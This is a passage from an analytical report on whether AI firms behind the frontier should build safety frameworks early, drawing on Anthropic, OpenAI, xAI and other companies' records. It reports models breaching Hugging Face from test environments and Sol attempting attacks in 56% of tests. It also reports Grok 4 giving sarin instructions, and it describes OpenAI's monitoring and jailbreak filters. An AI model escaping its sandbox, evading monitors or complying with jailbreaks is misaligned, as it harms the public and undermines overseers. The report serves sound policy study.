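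A firm that plans to copy the leaders' work also needs them to finish it well before the firm needs it. The leaders haven't finished at SL4 and SL5, so a follower six months behind might reach the relevant threshold before anyone has a complete system to copy.

### Help from AI

AI that writes most of a firm's code could shorten preparation further. Engineers could use it to build access controls, connect filters to a product or automate the scoring of tests. If it made the six months of software work ten times faster, L would fall by 5.4 months, and a firm that also copied the leaders' designs would need 9.6 months instead of 18. With six months of warning, the firm would be 3.6 months late and lose $72 million. If the other costs stayed the same, the break-even chance for an early start would rise from 12% to 37%.

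That is a large change, and it makes waiting reasonable for many firms that doubt they will ever reach a threshold. But even if AI wrote all the software instantly, hiring, vetting and rehearsal would still take eight months, which is longer than the warning time.

AI might eventually do some of the evaluators' work too, which would shorten hiring. Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, including drafting short research articles, and concluded that they could not yet automate that work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Its staff do similar but not identical work to an evaluation team at an AI developer, and models are improving fast. A firm that expects to need evaluators in three years might reasonably bet on needing fewer of them, but the bet would be riskier if it expected to need them next year.

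AI also helps attackers, so a firm may need stronger defenses than it planned. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. A firm that takes a few weeks to install updates might once have been safe from all but skilled attackers. It now has to install them much faster or limit what an intruder can reach.

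The same tools also speed up AI development, which shortens W. If AI halves both numbers in the worked example, L falls to 9 months and W to 3, so a firm that waited would be 6 months late instead of 12. But if AI speeds up research more than it speeds up hiring and vetting, L might fall only to 15 months while W falls to 2. The firm would then be 13 months late, one month more than in the original example.

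## What early preparation achieved and distorted at leading firms

The worked example assumed that a safety process takes 18 months to prepare and that a firm must later rebuild half of it. Anthropic's record gives some evidence on both. The company set out its level 3 safeguards in September 2023, before any of its models needed them, and activated them in May 2025, about 20 months later. In February 2026 it rewrote the whole policy.

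The most detailed insider account comes from Holden Karnofsky, who led that rewrite. In 2023 he worked with METR to develop the idea of such policies and pitch it to AI companies. He began advising Anthropic on its policy about a year after the company adopted it, and joined full-time in January 2025. He has reason to criticize the old version, since he wrote its replacement, but also to defend the approach, since he helped invent it and works for the company. His account is most convincing when he describes what staff had to do, and less so when he estimates what Anthropic would have done without a policy.

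### Twenty months to level 3

Level 3 has two parts. One should stop people with fairly modest resources and expertise from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. The other should prevent theft of the model's weights.

Anthropic changed the requirements several times. In October 2024 it replaced detailed lists of measures with descriptions of what the safeguards should achieve, and allowed six months between full assessments instead of three. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over more thorough testing and better methods. Supporters of waiting would expect this, since staff were working to meet a timetable rather than to learn as much as they could. But Anthropic found the problem by trying the schedule, and fixed it before level 3 took effect.

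In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to have tests for each level ready by the time its models reached the level below. On May 14, in the same month it activated level 3, it also narrowed the security standard. The threats covered by the standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and now they excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that people seeking help with weapons were more likely to get it by tricking a model than by stealing one, and that few employees would be capable of a theft.

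That reasoning may be sound, but it means 20 months was the time needed for the narrower standard. Karnofsky thinks stopping skilled technical employees who already had access to the weights would have been unrealistic in the time available. A firm that wants protection against such employees should plan to prepare for longer.

Anthropic also never got a clear sign that its models had crossed the threshold. It activated level 3 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. Nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-resourced randomized trial. Anthropic says its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly. Longer studies might settle the question, but more powerful models are available by the time those studies finish.

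A firm that waits for a clear sign before it starts building may therefore start too late. One that acts on its first serious doubt, as Anthropic did, will have less time to prepare than it expected and may build safeguards that its model didn't need.

### Why the jailbreak defenses worked

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a question it should refuse. Anthropic developed Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check what users ask and what the model answers, to stop jailbreaks about weapons. Karnofsky believes the company's safety policy made its defenses stronger than they would otherwise have been, and says the policy was largely why researchers gave the filters priority.

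Inventing the filters was only part of the work. Engineers had to connect them to Anthropic's products, keep them fast and cheap to run, and update the products whenever the filters changed. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless questions were blocked, and decide who would be exempt. Companies that sell access to Anthropic's models on their own platforms had to run the same filters.

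Suppose a vaccine researcher complains that the filter keeps blocking routine questions. The sales team wants to keep the customer, the safety team has to judge whether the researcher is trustworthy, and engineers have to build an exemption that nobody else can use. If any of these teams leaves the problem to the others, the customer may leave or the filter may let dangerous requests through. At Anthropic, the people involved had different managers and priorities, and they didn't all agree on what was dangerous.

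Karnofsky thinks the policy helped because everyone knew that strong jailbreak defenses were a public goal with the leadership's support. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, met regularly with staff from many departments and took part in decisions that might weaken the defenses. Karnofsky calls this kind of public goal or rule a forcing function, meaning that it makes an organization finish work it would otherwise postpone. He thinks it works mainly because missing the goal would be embarrassing, even if the company could legally change its mind.

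Writing about the safeguards had a similar effect. In May 2025 Anthropic prepared a report explaining to its board and the public why it believed it met the level 3 standard. Karnofsky, who worked on it, says collecting the information in one place gave the company a much better idea of its weaknesses. When staff later proposed changes to the filters, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain those changes in the next update.

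A follower that copied the filters would still have to get its own sales, engineering and safety teams to run them properly. A small firm would have fewer departments to coordinate but also fewer people to do the work.

The policy's contribution to the success is harder to determine. Anthropic reports that some other companies have adopted similar filters against biological weapons, and it credits its policy with encouraging them to do so. But if several companies with different policies ended up with similar filters, Anthropic might have built its filters without the policy. No comparable firm started at the same time without a policy. Karnofsky is also unsure that the result was worth the effort, since moderate protection on a wider range of topics might have been more useful than very strong protection on a few.

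### What the security goal crowded out

The policy also led Anthropic to build its security capacity faster, which Karnofsky considers good. He is less sure about how the company used that capacity. Much of the effort went into protecting model weights, particularly by limiting how fast data could leave the company's network.

Such a limit is useful because model weights are very large files. A thief who can send out a gigabyte per second needs about 17 minutes to take one terabyte of weights. At one megabyte per second, the theft would take more than 11 days, and somebody might notice in that time.

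Karnofsky calls this a pretty good bet. But he worries that it drew attention away from the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that protect a company against all sorts of attack. A bandwidth limit, for example, doesn't help much against an intruder who uses a stolen password to read customer records.

The staff also disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought they had to stop sophisticated colleagues with authorized access to the weights, and others had a lower bar in mind. Anthropic finally adopted the lower bar, which Karnofsky thinks it would probably have met even without the bandwidth limits, one of its most demanding security projects.

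He gives no figures on spending or break-ins, so outsiders can't check whether the ordinary fixes suffered. Still, a trailing firm with only two or three security engineers would probably find the same trade-off harder.

### Goals that nobody could reach

Preparation went worst for the levels above level 3. Anthropic had left them largely undefined, but Karnofsky says people generally understood them to require protecting model weights from state-backed attackers, and perhaps making the models resistant to their jailbreaks. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance its models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protections ready by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar.

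According to Karnofsky, the level 3 work then lost its urgency. The staff could try long shots that would probably waste a lot of effort, or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirements wouldn't apply soon. The goal motivated people much less once they couldn't reach it.

The higher levels also put pressure on risk assessment, because Anthropic's policy would require a pause or slowdown if the company declared that a model had crossed one of these thresholds. Karnofsky describes enormous pressure to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls, but he was in a poor position to notice if the pressure had affected his own judgment.

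For example, a firm's tests might suggest a 50% chance that its model has crossed a threshold, when its policy requires a one-year pause if it has. The firm can carry on if an evaluator reports "probably not", but a report of "probably" may cost it hundreds of millions of dollars and will draw many more questions about the test. Even if nobody lies, the firm will check alarming results more carefully than reassuring ones, so its errors will tend to understate the risk.

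Karnofsky traces the problem to how he and others chose the goals. They asked what it would take to keep the risk low, rather than what a company could do in the time available. He assumed companies would object to anything unachievable, and he didn't expect the policies to become so hard to revise.

He now thinks a public goal should be ambitious, achievable and still worth reaching if circumstances change. He compares this to running five kilometers, which he would do faster if he were trying to beat his own best time than if he were trying to set a world record.

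A trailing firm with four safety staff could promise to withstand state-backed thieves within two years, but it would almost certainly fail, and its staff would know that from the start. It could instead promise that by June only ten named engineers will be able to copy its model weights, and that an outside team will have tried to break in. Keeping that promise would take substantial work across the company, but the firm could do it, and the work would make theft by ordinary criminals harder however capable the models turn out to be.

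But the rule is easier to apply in hindsight. Karnofsky says the jailbreak defenses "turned out" to be achievable, but nobody could have been sure of that in 2023. Firms that set only goals their staff already believe they can reach may leave out some that would have succeeded.

### Roadmaps and Risk Reports

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The old requirements for very capable models are now mostly recommendations to the industry. In place of some of its former promises, Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists its goals, and Risk Reports, which assess how dangerous its models are.

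When choosing goals for the Roadmap, Karnofsky and his colleagues asked who would have to be involved in each one and whether those people thought it was doable. They also asked when they might regret committing to it because other work had become more valuable. One goal is for Anthropic's own testing, much of it automated, to find more jailbreaks than the hundreds of outside participants in its bug bounty program. Another is to keep central records of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behavior by employees or the models.

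Anthropic can change these goals, though it says it will try not to lower a goal simply because it has missed it. It must disclose missed goals in its next Risk Report. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* cites level 3 as evidence that a public goal can get departments to work together, and the company hopes to repeat that success.

Risk Reports appear every three to six months. They cover all of Anthropic's public models, as well as internal ones that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. They must assess the overall risk, describe the safeguards and explain why Anthropic believes the benefits justify going ahead. Under the old policy, finding a high risk could force the company to pause. Karnofsky expects staff to be more honest in a Risk Report because it only has to describe the risk.

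The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models already create similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve it too. This check is useful because trailing firms will often be tempted to use that argument.

Outside review is mandatory only if the Trust asks for it, or if the report covers a model that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research and leaves out information that an outside researcher would need. Anthropic says it is working toward regular outside review before it becomes mandatory.

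The company hasn't ruled out pausing either. It says it would delay development if it had a clear lead with an extremely capable model and couldn't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. It would also delay if all its relevant competitors had strong safeguards and it hadn't matched them. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause.

In August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page report and said it wouldn't need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described there, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Outsiders can check that argument for mistakes, but Anthropic both wrote it and decided that it was good enough.

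### The broken promise

Many people understood the old policy as a promise that Anthropic would stop if it couldn't make its models safe. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), argues that the company broke that promise after benefiting from people's trust in it. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of the company, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

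Version 2 of the policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protections. But Mowshowitz points out that the company had presented this provision as meant only for emergencies. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports version 3, concedes that much of the original text and many statements by staff in 2023 and 2024 made the commitments seem far more binding than they were. He says this showed poor judgment, and includes himself among the employees at fault.

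Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change openly instead of quietly breaking the policy just before a release. His main objection is that a list of aspirations is likely to have less force than the old commitments, which worked because people would be angry if the company broke them. In a follow-up with the same main title, he concludes that Anthropic has almost no meaningful commitments left about releasing models.

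Karnofsky replies that the old policy's force came mostly from a shared understanding that the leadership cared about a goal, not from the threat of a pause. He adds that more specific and realistic goals might have even more force. But he admits this is an open question. It can't be settled by looking at the level 3 work, because at the time Anthropic had both a public goal and an apparent threat to pause if it missed that goal.

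Williams and Freund take a more favorable view in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, published on GovAI's website, though they say their first reaction was rather negative because dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A real pause would also have been a credible sign that the company took the danger seriously, and might have prompted others to act. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises but not the Roadmap and Risk Reports.

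Williams and Freund came to prefer the new policy because they thought the alternatives were worse. Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind its competitors, or kept it on paper and later used the escape clause. The second option would have encouraged it to claim that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. Williams and Freund think it was better to admit the constraint, partly because they had always considered a pause unlikely. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers disagree and want Anthropic to restore its commitment to pause.

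The disagreement is partly about what Anthropic's promise to pause did while it existed. If the company was never going to pause, dropping the promise lost it some trust and not much else. But the prospect of a pause may have made Anthropic work harder on its safeguards, in which case it has given up an incentive that helped produce the level 3 defenses.

Trailing firms can avoid part of this problem by making promises they can keep even if their rivals do nothing. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have committed to minimum staffing or funding for its safety goals, or to getting the board's approval before releasing models above a certain level of ability.

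### OpenAI slows its training

Six months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, OpenAI slowed down. On August 7, 2026, the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. A model is at that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from only a general goal.

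OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework long before any model came close to critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how the company used the framework for the model Astra. Evaluators saw Astra's results improve greatly over a few days. The company asked experts for their assessments and reached its conclusion the night before the announcement. It then paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all tasks in which the model could act on its own.

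The level mattered because OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development, as well as before release, once a model is at Critical. Without that rule, the company might have kept using Astra internally and treated the test results as a problem to solve before launch.

Experienced evaluators also helped. Astra scored 100% on the hacking test ExploitBench. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built its own version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. On September 1 OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level, making it the company's first model to get that rating.

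The framework was not the only cause of the slowdown. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company also stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its models breached Hugging Face in July. In this stage of training, a model practices tasks and learns from the results. OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer while it set higher safety and security standards, and restarted it on August 28.

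### What OpenAI's process missed

The same process had not prevented the breach. OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs in May and June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI had been monitoring what it considered its riskiest work, such as its main reinforcement learning runs and its employees' use of new models, but not every training run and test in which a model could use tools. One of the two models involved in the breach was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, one level below Critical. A firm that waits until a model is rated Critical to secure its test environments may therefore be too late, because a less capable model can already escape a weakly secured one.

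OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the repairs. The company strengthened the barriers between its test environments and the internet. For models at least as capable as Sol, it extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools. Detectors that use little computing power now check a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If staff receive a top-priority alert and can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, they should pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitored work uses about 20% more computing power as a result.

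The company also turned the breach into a test. It gave models the hardest tasks from the evaluation its agents had been running at the time and checked whether they attacked the surrounding systems instead of doing the work. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI could learn this only because it had people who could investigate the failure and design a new evaluation within weeks.

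OpenAI has continued to tighten its rules. In November, it published separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Training now runs offline, and a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway. Staff can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

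Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting its framework, most of which dates from 2023. Anthropic likewise replaced most of its plans for higher levels before its models reached them. Both cases support the assumption that early work needs a lot of rebuilding. But the parts the firms kept were valuable. Anthropic still uses its level 3 protections, and OpenAI's threshold from the old framework triggered the restrictions on Astra.

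A firm can also change who carries out its safety framework. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among existing teams. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) says that OpenAI denies disbanding the team and maintains that the leaders responsible for each danger report to its head of safety. Staff still identified Astra's possible Critical abilities about a week later, so the change didn't stop the evaluations, though its longer-term effects are unclear.

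OpenAI says the new security standards caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but the delays to its main training runs lasted weeks, compared with 12 months in the worked example. Supporters of early preparation would predict such short delays for a firm that already had evaluators, monitoring software and a rule for this situation. But OpenAI also had far more engineers and money than a trailing firm, and it could keep selling its existing models while it made the repairs.

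## The record of firms behind the frontier

Most trailing firms don't have the engineers or money to copy OpenAI's response to Astra, so their own histories are a better guide to how early preparation affects firms like them. If preparing early helps, the firms that built more extensive safety processes sooner should have coped better as their models improved.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is the easiest of these firms to follow. It published four versions of its safety framework in less than a year and a half, and during that time it released a model that could plausibly help people make weapons.

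### Grok 4 arrived before its safeguards

xAI published the first version of its framework, *Risk Management Framework (Draft)*, in February 2025, when the Seoul signatories' frameworks were due. It listed public tests of weapons-related biology and hacking but gave each limit as "X%", with an example figure beside it. The example for a virology test was 15%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% and the best models of January 2025 scored 35.4%. The example for a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology was 65%, although GPT-4 had already scored 82.2%.

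xAI probably meant these as limits on what its Grok models would answer once their safeguards were on, so a knowledgeable model that refused to answer could pass. As an early warning about a model's underlying ability, they would have been useless, because other companies' models had already passed them.

The draft also applied only to models "not currently in development". xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), the third version, dates the start of Grok 4's training to about September 2024. Read literally, the draft therefore never covered Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025.

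According to the original model card for xAI's Grok 4, the UK's AI Security Institute found that without safeguards the model posed a plausible risk of helping a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon, much like other leading models. xAI later removed this passage without announcing the change, but *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on the blog AI Lab Watch, preserves the text. The critic writes that Grok 4 had no meaningful guardrails at launch. On August 20 xAI published a new framework and claimed that the safeguards were in place. About a week later, the critic asked Grok 4 for detailed instructions for making sarin, a nerve agent, and it complied. It began refusing soon afterward.

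When Anthropic faced a similar problem two months earlier, its level 3 safeguards were ready, after about 20 months of preparation. xAI began training its first Grok model in August 2023, 23 months before it released Grok 4. If xAI had also needed 20 months, it would have had to start preparing by November 2023, when it had barely started building models.

This is good evidence that a new firm can reach a threshold quickly, and that an unready firm may release its model anyway. It is weaker evidence that xAI ran out of time. A filter that blocks obvious questions about sarin doesn't take 20 months to build, and xAI added one within weeks of the launch, so it could have added one beforehand. Defenses that hold up against a persistent attacker take much longer, but the critic doubts that xAI had the will to build them even if it had the staff. More warning wouldn't do much for a company that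 lacks the will.

### Four frameworks, fewer numbers

xAI's later revisions became more thorough about procedure and less specific about results.

| Version | Numerical limits on release | Protection of model weights |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 (draft) | Examples only | Intends to stop a motivated thief who doesn't work for a state |
| August 2025 | Answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions; lies in fewer than half of honesty tests | Claims it can stop such a thief |
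| December 2025 | The same two | The same claim, with examples of the measures used |
| June 2026 | None | Promises a written goal that covers insiders and state-sponsored thieves |

Parts of the August version were a real advance. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) identified five steps in making a biological or chemical weapon that xAI's models shouldn't substantially help with, such as getting around controls on restricted supplies. xAI worked out these steps with SecureBio, RAND and other outside specialists, and used filters to watch for the same topics. It also built its set of restricted questions with SecureBio.

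The honesty limit was much less useful. It relied on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to the same question asked neutrally and under pressure. In one item, the model plays a marketing assistant at a zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the model says yes but gives the opposite answer when asked neutrally, it has lied. The critic objects that this measures whether a model will lie when its instructions push it to, not whether it has harmful goals of its own. A model hiding such goals would try to look honest in a test.

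The limit was also lenient, because evasive answers don't count as lies. Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases and was honest in 14%. A successor that lied in 49% of cases and gave evasive answers in the rest would have met xAI's standard without giving one honest answer.

The security claim was hard to believe as well. In February xAI was still only planning to be able to keep out motivated thieves, and six months later it reported that it could. By Thiergart's estimate from that May, this would have put xAI level with or ahead of most leading labs. On the day xAI made the claim, news came out that it had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of users' conversations with Grok. The following week, Musk said an engineer had taken the company's entire code repository. Neither incident involved model weights, but *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that outsiders can bribe or blackmail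 an insider, so a firm that can't stop its own engineers from taking its code can't be sure of stopping criminals. xAI could have supported its claim by letting an auditor examine its security and comment publicly, or by publishing the results of a test break-in with the sensitive details removed.

xAI dated the next version December 30, 2025, two days before California's new law took effect. xAI gave the framework a new name, stated that it complied with the law, and made the employees responsible for each risk carry out periodic audits. It also promised to check for dangers such as a model evading oversight before using the model widely inside the company. But much of the text came straight from August, including a stray footnote in the middle of a sentence. The assessment of cyberattacks hadn't changed either. It still described xAI's "current models" as less able than a human professional,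 and relied on training them to refuse.

Six months later, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) described frontier models as good enough to give attackers meaningful help with finding targets, developing attacks and carrying them out. This describes the industry's models in general, so it doesn't prove that Grok improved that much in six months. But a firm that relied on the December assessment to decide when to start building cyber defenses would have had very little warning.

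The June version uses the vocabulary of the EU's Code of Practice. It adds large-scale manipulation to the list of dangers, requires a full risk assessment at least once a year, and forbids a public release until xAI has judged the risks acceptable. It no longer names any tests, and it drops both numerical limits. Dropping the honesty limit did little harm, but dropping the limit on answering restricted questions matters more, since an outsider with a list of those questions could have checked whether Grok answered more than one in 20. Nobody outside the company can check an "overall judgment" that way.

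The deadlines for the Paris summit, the California law and the EU rules each seem to have prompted xAI to publish something. At Anthropic, a public goal led several departments to build and run a filter, but there is little sign that xAI's deadlines led to a larger safety team. The critic counted only a few safety staff in 2025, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful team the next summer. A deadline probably helps only with the thing that is due, which in xAI's case was mainly a published policy.

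xAI's main substitute for a large testing team was the public. In its August and December 2025 frameworks it described Grok's presence on X, Musk's social network, as a way to find and fix problems quickly. This does bring problems to light. In July 2025 Grok posted praise of Adolf Hitler on X, and around New Year 2026 users got it to turn photographs of women and children into sexualized images. xAI responded to both, but only after people had been exposed to the harm. The method is also of little use against weapons risks, because someone seeking help with a pathogen won't ask in public. xAI acknowledged in August 2025 that most people use AI privately, which limits how much a company can learn from reports by others.

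### Meta's rise and Mistral's last place

The Future of Life Institute's index gives a rough comparison between xAI and other trailing firms. Between the winter 2025 edition and summer 2026, xAI fell from fourth to seventh, while Meta rose from sixth to fourth.

The change was smaller than the ranks suggest. Both companies had a D in the winter. Meta rose to a D+, averaging 1.32 on a scale where an A is worth 4, while xAI fell to an F with 0.65, just short of the 0.7 needed for a D-. The institute had also added measures for how companies handle major safety incidents and for military use. Both count toward the grade for current harms, where xAI got an F, so some of its fall may come from the new measures. Evidence collection ended on June 3, too early to include xAI's latest framework.

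Meta seems to have built more. The reviewers credit it with a more detailed account of the risks it looks for and how they might arise. It also pays outsiders who find flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe. The reviewers still want measurable thresholds and a way to audit the framework, and they criticize Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. A whistleblowing policy won't do much good if such agreements make employees afraid to use it.

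Mistral came last with a grade of 0.33. This was its first grade, so there is no earlier one to show whether it was improving. The reviewers found that its leaders often played down the risks of advanced AI and sometimes dismissed them, and that its models did badly on safety tests.

Mistral's models are fairly capable, though. Amazon (2026) included Mistral Large 4 in a comparison it published when launching its own open-weight model, Ergo. Mistral's model scored slightly below Claude Opus 4.8, from Anthropic's previous generation, on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering (59.1% to 60.1%), and above it on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line (30.1% to 20.8%). Mistral may have built safety processes since June, or kept some private. If it has done neither, it has little time left to prepare for models as capable as the ones that led Anthropic and OpenAI to add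 protections.

The index also allows a crude test of whether firms with better frameworks do less harm. It grades safety frameworks separately from "current harms", a category that includes safety benchmarks, privacy and incidents.

| Company | Safety framework | Current harms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | C- | D- |
| xAI | D | F |
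| Z.ai | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | C- |
| DeepSeek | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F |

Across all nine companies, the two sets of grades have a correlation of about 0.7 when converted into grade points. Most of that comes from the three leading firms, which have good grades in both sets. Among the other six, the correlation is only about 0.1.

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud account for much of the difference. Neither has published a safety framework, yet both got better grades for current harms than Meta or xAI, which have. The reviewers attribute much of the two companies' ratings to Chinese regulation. Outside rules can therefore make firms safer, at least for ordinary harms, even when the firms write little down themselves.

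The index offers little support for the claim that early frameworks made trailing firms safer. But six companies are far too few to show that frameworks make no difference. The same seven reviewers also graded both columns, so a good impression of a company in one may have raised its grade in the other. And current harms are a poor guide to catastrophic risks, since a company can protect its users' privacy and still be unable to tell whether its model would help a terrorist.

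### Amazon's practice runs and its open model

Amazon, which the index doesn't cover, seems to have come closer to what supporters of early preparation recommend. It published its framework for the Paris summit, promising safeguards once evaluations showed that a model had crossed a threshold for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or the automation of AI research.

Amazon then evaluated its own models against the framework, although they weren't among the world's best. It started with Nova Premier, and in January 2026 Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, from the company's responsible AI team, reported on Nova 2.0 Lite, one of the most capable reasoning models in its series. Repeating an evaluation gives a team practice and a set of baselines. It doesn't show what the company would do after an alarming result. To judge that, outsiders would need a case in which a test had delayed or changed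 a release.

Ergo, which Amazon released on December 1, 2026, is a much harder test of the process. Amazon reports that Ergo scored 65.4% on a private set of programming tasks, compared with 55.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 85.3% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. GPT-5.5 was one of the two models whose hacking skills had jumped unusually far that April. A company whose model beats GPT-5.5 at programming has good reason to find out how well it can hack before giving anyone else access, even though programming and hacking are different skills and Ergo is still about six months behind the best closed models.

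The scores Amazon published at the launch cover programming, science and office work. Companies usually put weapons and hacking evaluations in other documents, so these scores don't show which dangerous abilities Amazon tested for.

Because Ergo's weights are public, Amazon can't add safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded. The day after the launch, Cornelißen (2026) reported in *Amazon Ergo* that the license forbids users from deliberately bypassing the model's protections, and that versions without those protections were already circulating online. The license gives Amazon grounds to act against people who use such a version, if it can find them, but no way to switch the model off.

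The model's size offers some protection. According to Cornelißen, the smallest official version takes up 626 gigabytes and needs at least four or eight of the latest data-center chips, depending on the type. A home computer can't run it, but a criminal group with enough money could rent the hardware.

A promise to apply safeguards after a model crosses a threshold works reasonably well if the company runs the model itself. Suppose a company finds in March that a model it released in January gives dangerous answers about pathogens. The company can install a better filter that week if customers use the model through its servers. If they have downloaded the weights, it can only publish a warning and improve its next model. Trailing firms release many of the best open-weight models, so they often have to finish evaluating before release.

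Large companies also have to make sure that a process built by one team reaches the others. Amazon's Nova team wrote the January evaluation, but another group, Frontier Model Research, announced Ergo. Amazon's framework applies to the whole company, but whether a group follows it depends on its managers asking the experienced evaluators for help in time.

### Microsoft's head start

Microsoft published its first framework for testing dangerous models in February 2025, when it had little of its own to test and relied mainly on OpenAI for its most capable models. Its AI division previewed its first large language model, MAI-1-preview, that August, and by 2026 it had MAI-Thinking-1.

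This head start should have been an advantage, because Microsoft didn't have to invent a screening procedure while a promising model was waiting for release, and it had time to practice on other developers' models. It is harder to tell whether the early rules changed how Microsoft built or released MAI-Thinking-1. The model's strong results in mathematics and programming are a reason to test it for dangerous abilities, but they don't show whether it has them. Outsiders also can't tell from those results whether the model should have gone on to the deeper assessment, because Microsoft's framework doesn't give a score at which a model counts as frontier.

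### What the scores reward

Two studies have compared companies more systematically than these case histories do. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from December 2025, scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The median company scored about 18%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 54%.

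No real company came close to that second figure, because the best practices are spread across different firms. If there were only two criteria, a firm that scored 60% on setting thresholds and 0% on auditing would average 30%, as would a firm with the reverse scores. A third firm that copied the stronger practice from each would average 60%.

This is encouraging for supporters of waiting, because a trailing firm could triple the median score by combining other companies' published ideas. But the study grades what companies write, so a firm that copied every good paragraph and hired nobody would get the same 54% as a firm that carried out all of it. xAI's four frameworks show how far a firm's written plans can get ahead of its staffing.

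*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping eight commitments made to the US government from 2023 onward. On the commitment to protect their model weights, the average score was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of security, so a company with excellent defenses that it keeps secret gets the same score as one with hardly any. Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed account of a company's defenses would help a thief. But a company that wants credit for good security can hire an auditor and publish the verdict without the details. When eleven companies publish no evidence, it is reasonable to suspect that some of them have weak security.

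The Future of Life Institute's index also rewards openness. Ten of its 37 measures concern information sharing, and one of them is whether the company took part in the institute's own survey. Meta answered the survey and xAI did not. An open company is probably somewhat safer, because outsiders can find its mistakes. But a firm could raise its grade by answering questions about its safety team without improving the team.

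### Money and attention

Even perfect scores wouldn't show that preparing early made a firm do better. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind started early and get the best grades, but they also have more money and researchers than almost any other firm. A rich firm can pay for both a large evaluation team and a fast response when something goes wrong. It might still have done better than a poor firm that started on time, even if it had started two years later.

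How much a company's leaders care about safety probably matters a lot, since money doesn't explain everything. xAI could afford to train a model as dangerous as its leading competitors' models, so it could surely have afforded more than a few safety staff. Amazon and Microsoft are richer than Anthropic but began publishing frameworks more than a year after it did. Leaders' concern would also affect both sides of the comparison, because leaders who worry about safety will start early and also react more seriously when a test goes badly.

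Public attention distorts the comparison in another way. Suppose one conversation in ten million goes badly wrong and ends up in the news. A company with a billion conversations a month will have about a hundred public incidents a month, while one with a million will have about one every ten months. The smaller company looks safer, though its model fails at the same rate. Attention also pushes the larger company to publish policies and hire safety staff, so a simple comparison could make it seem that more safety staff lead to more incidents.

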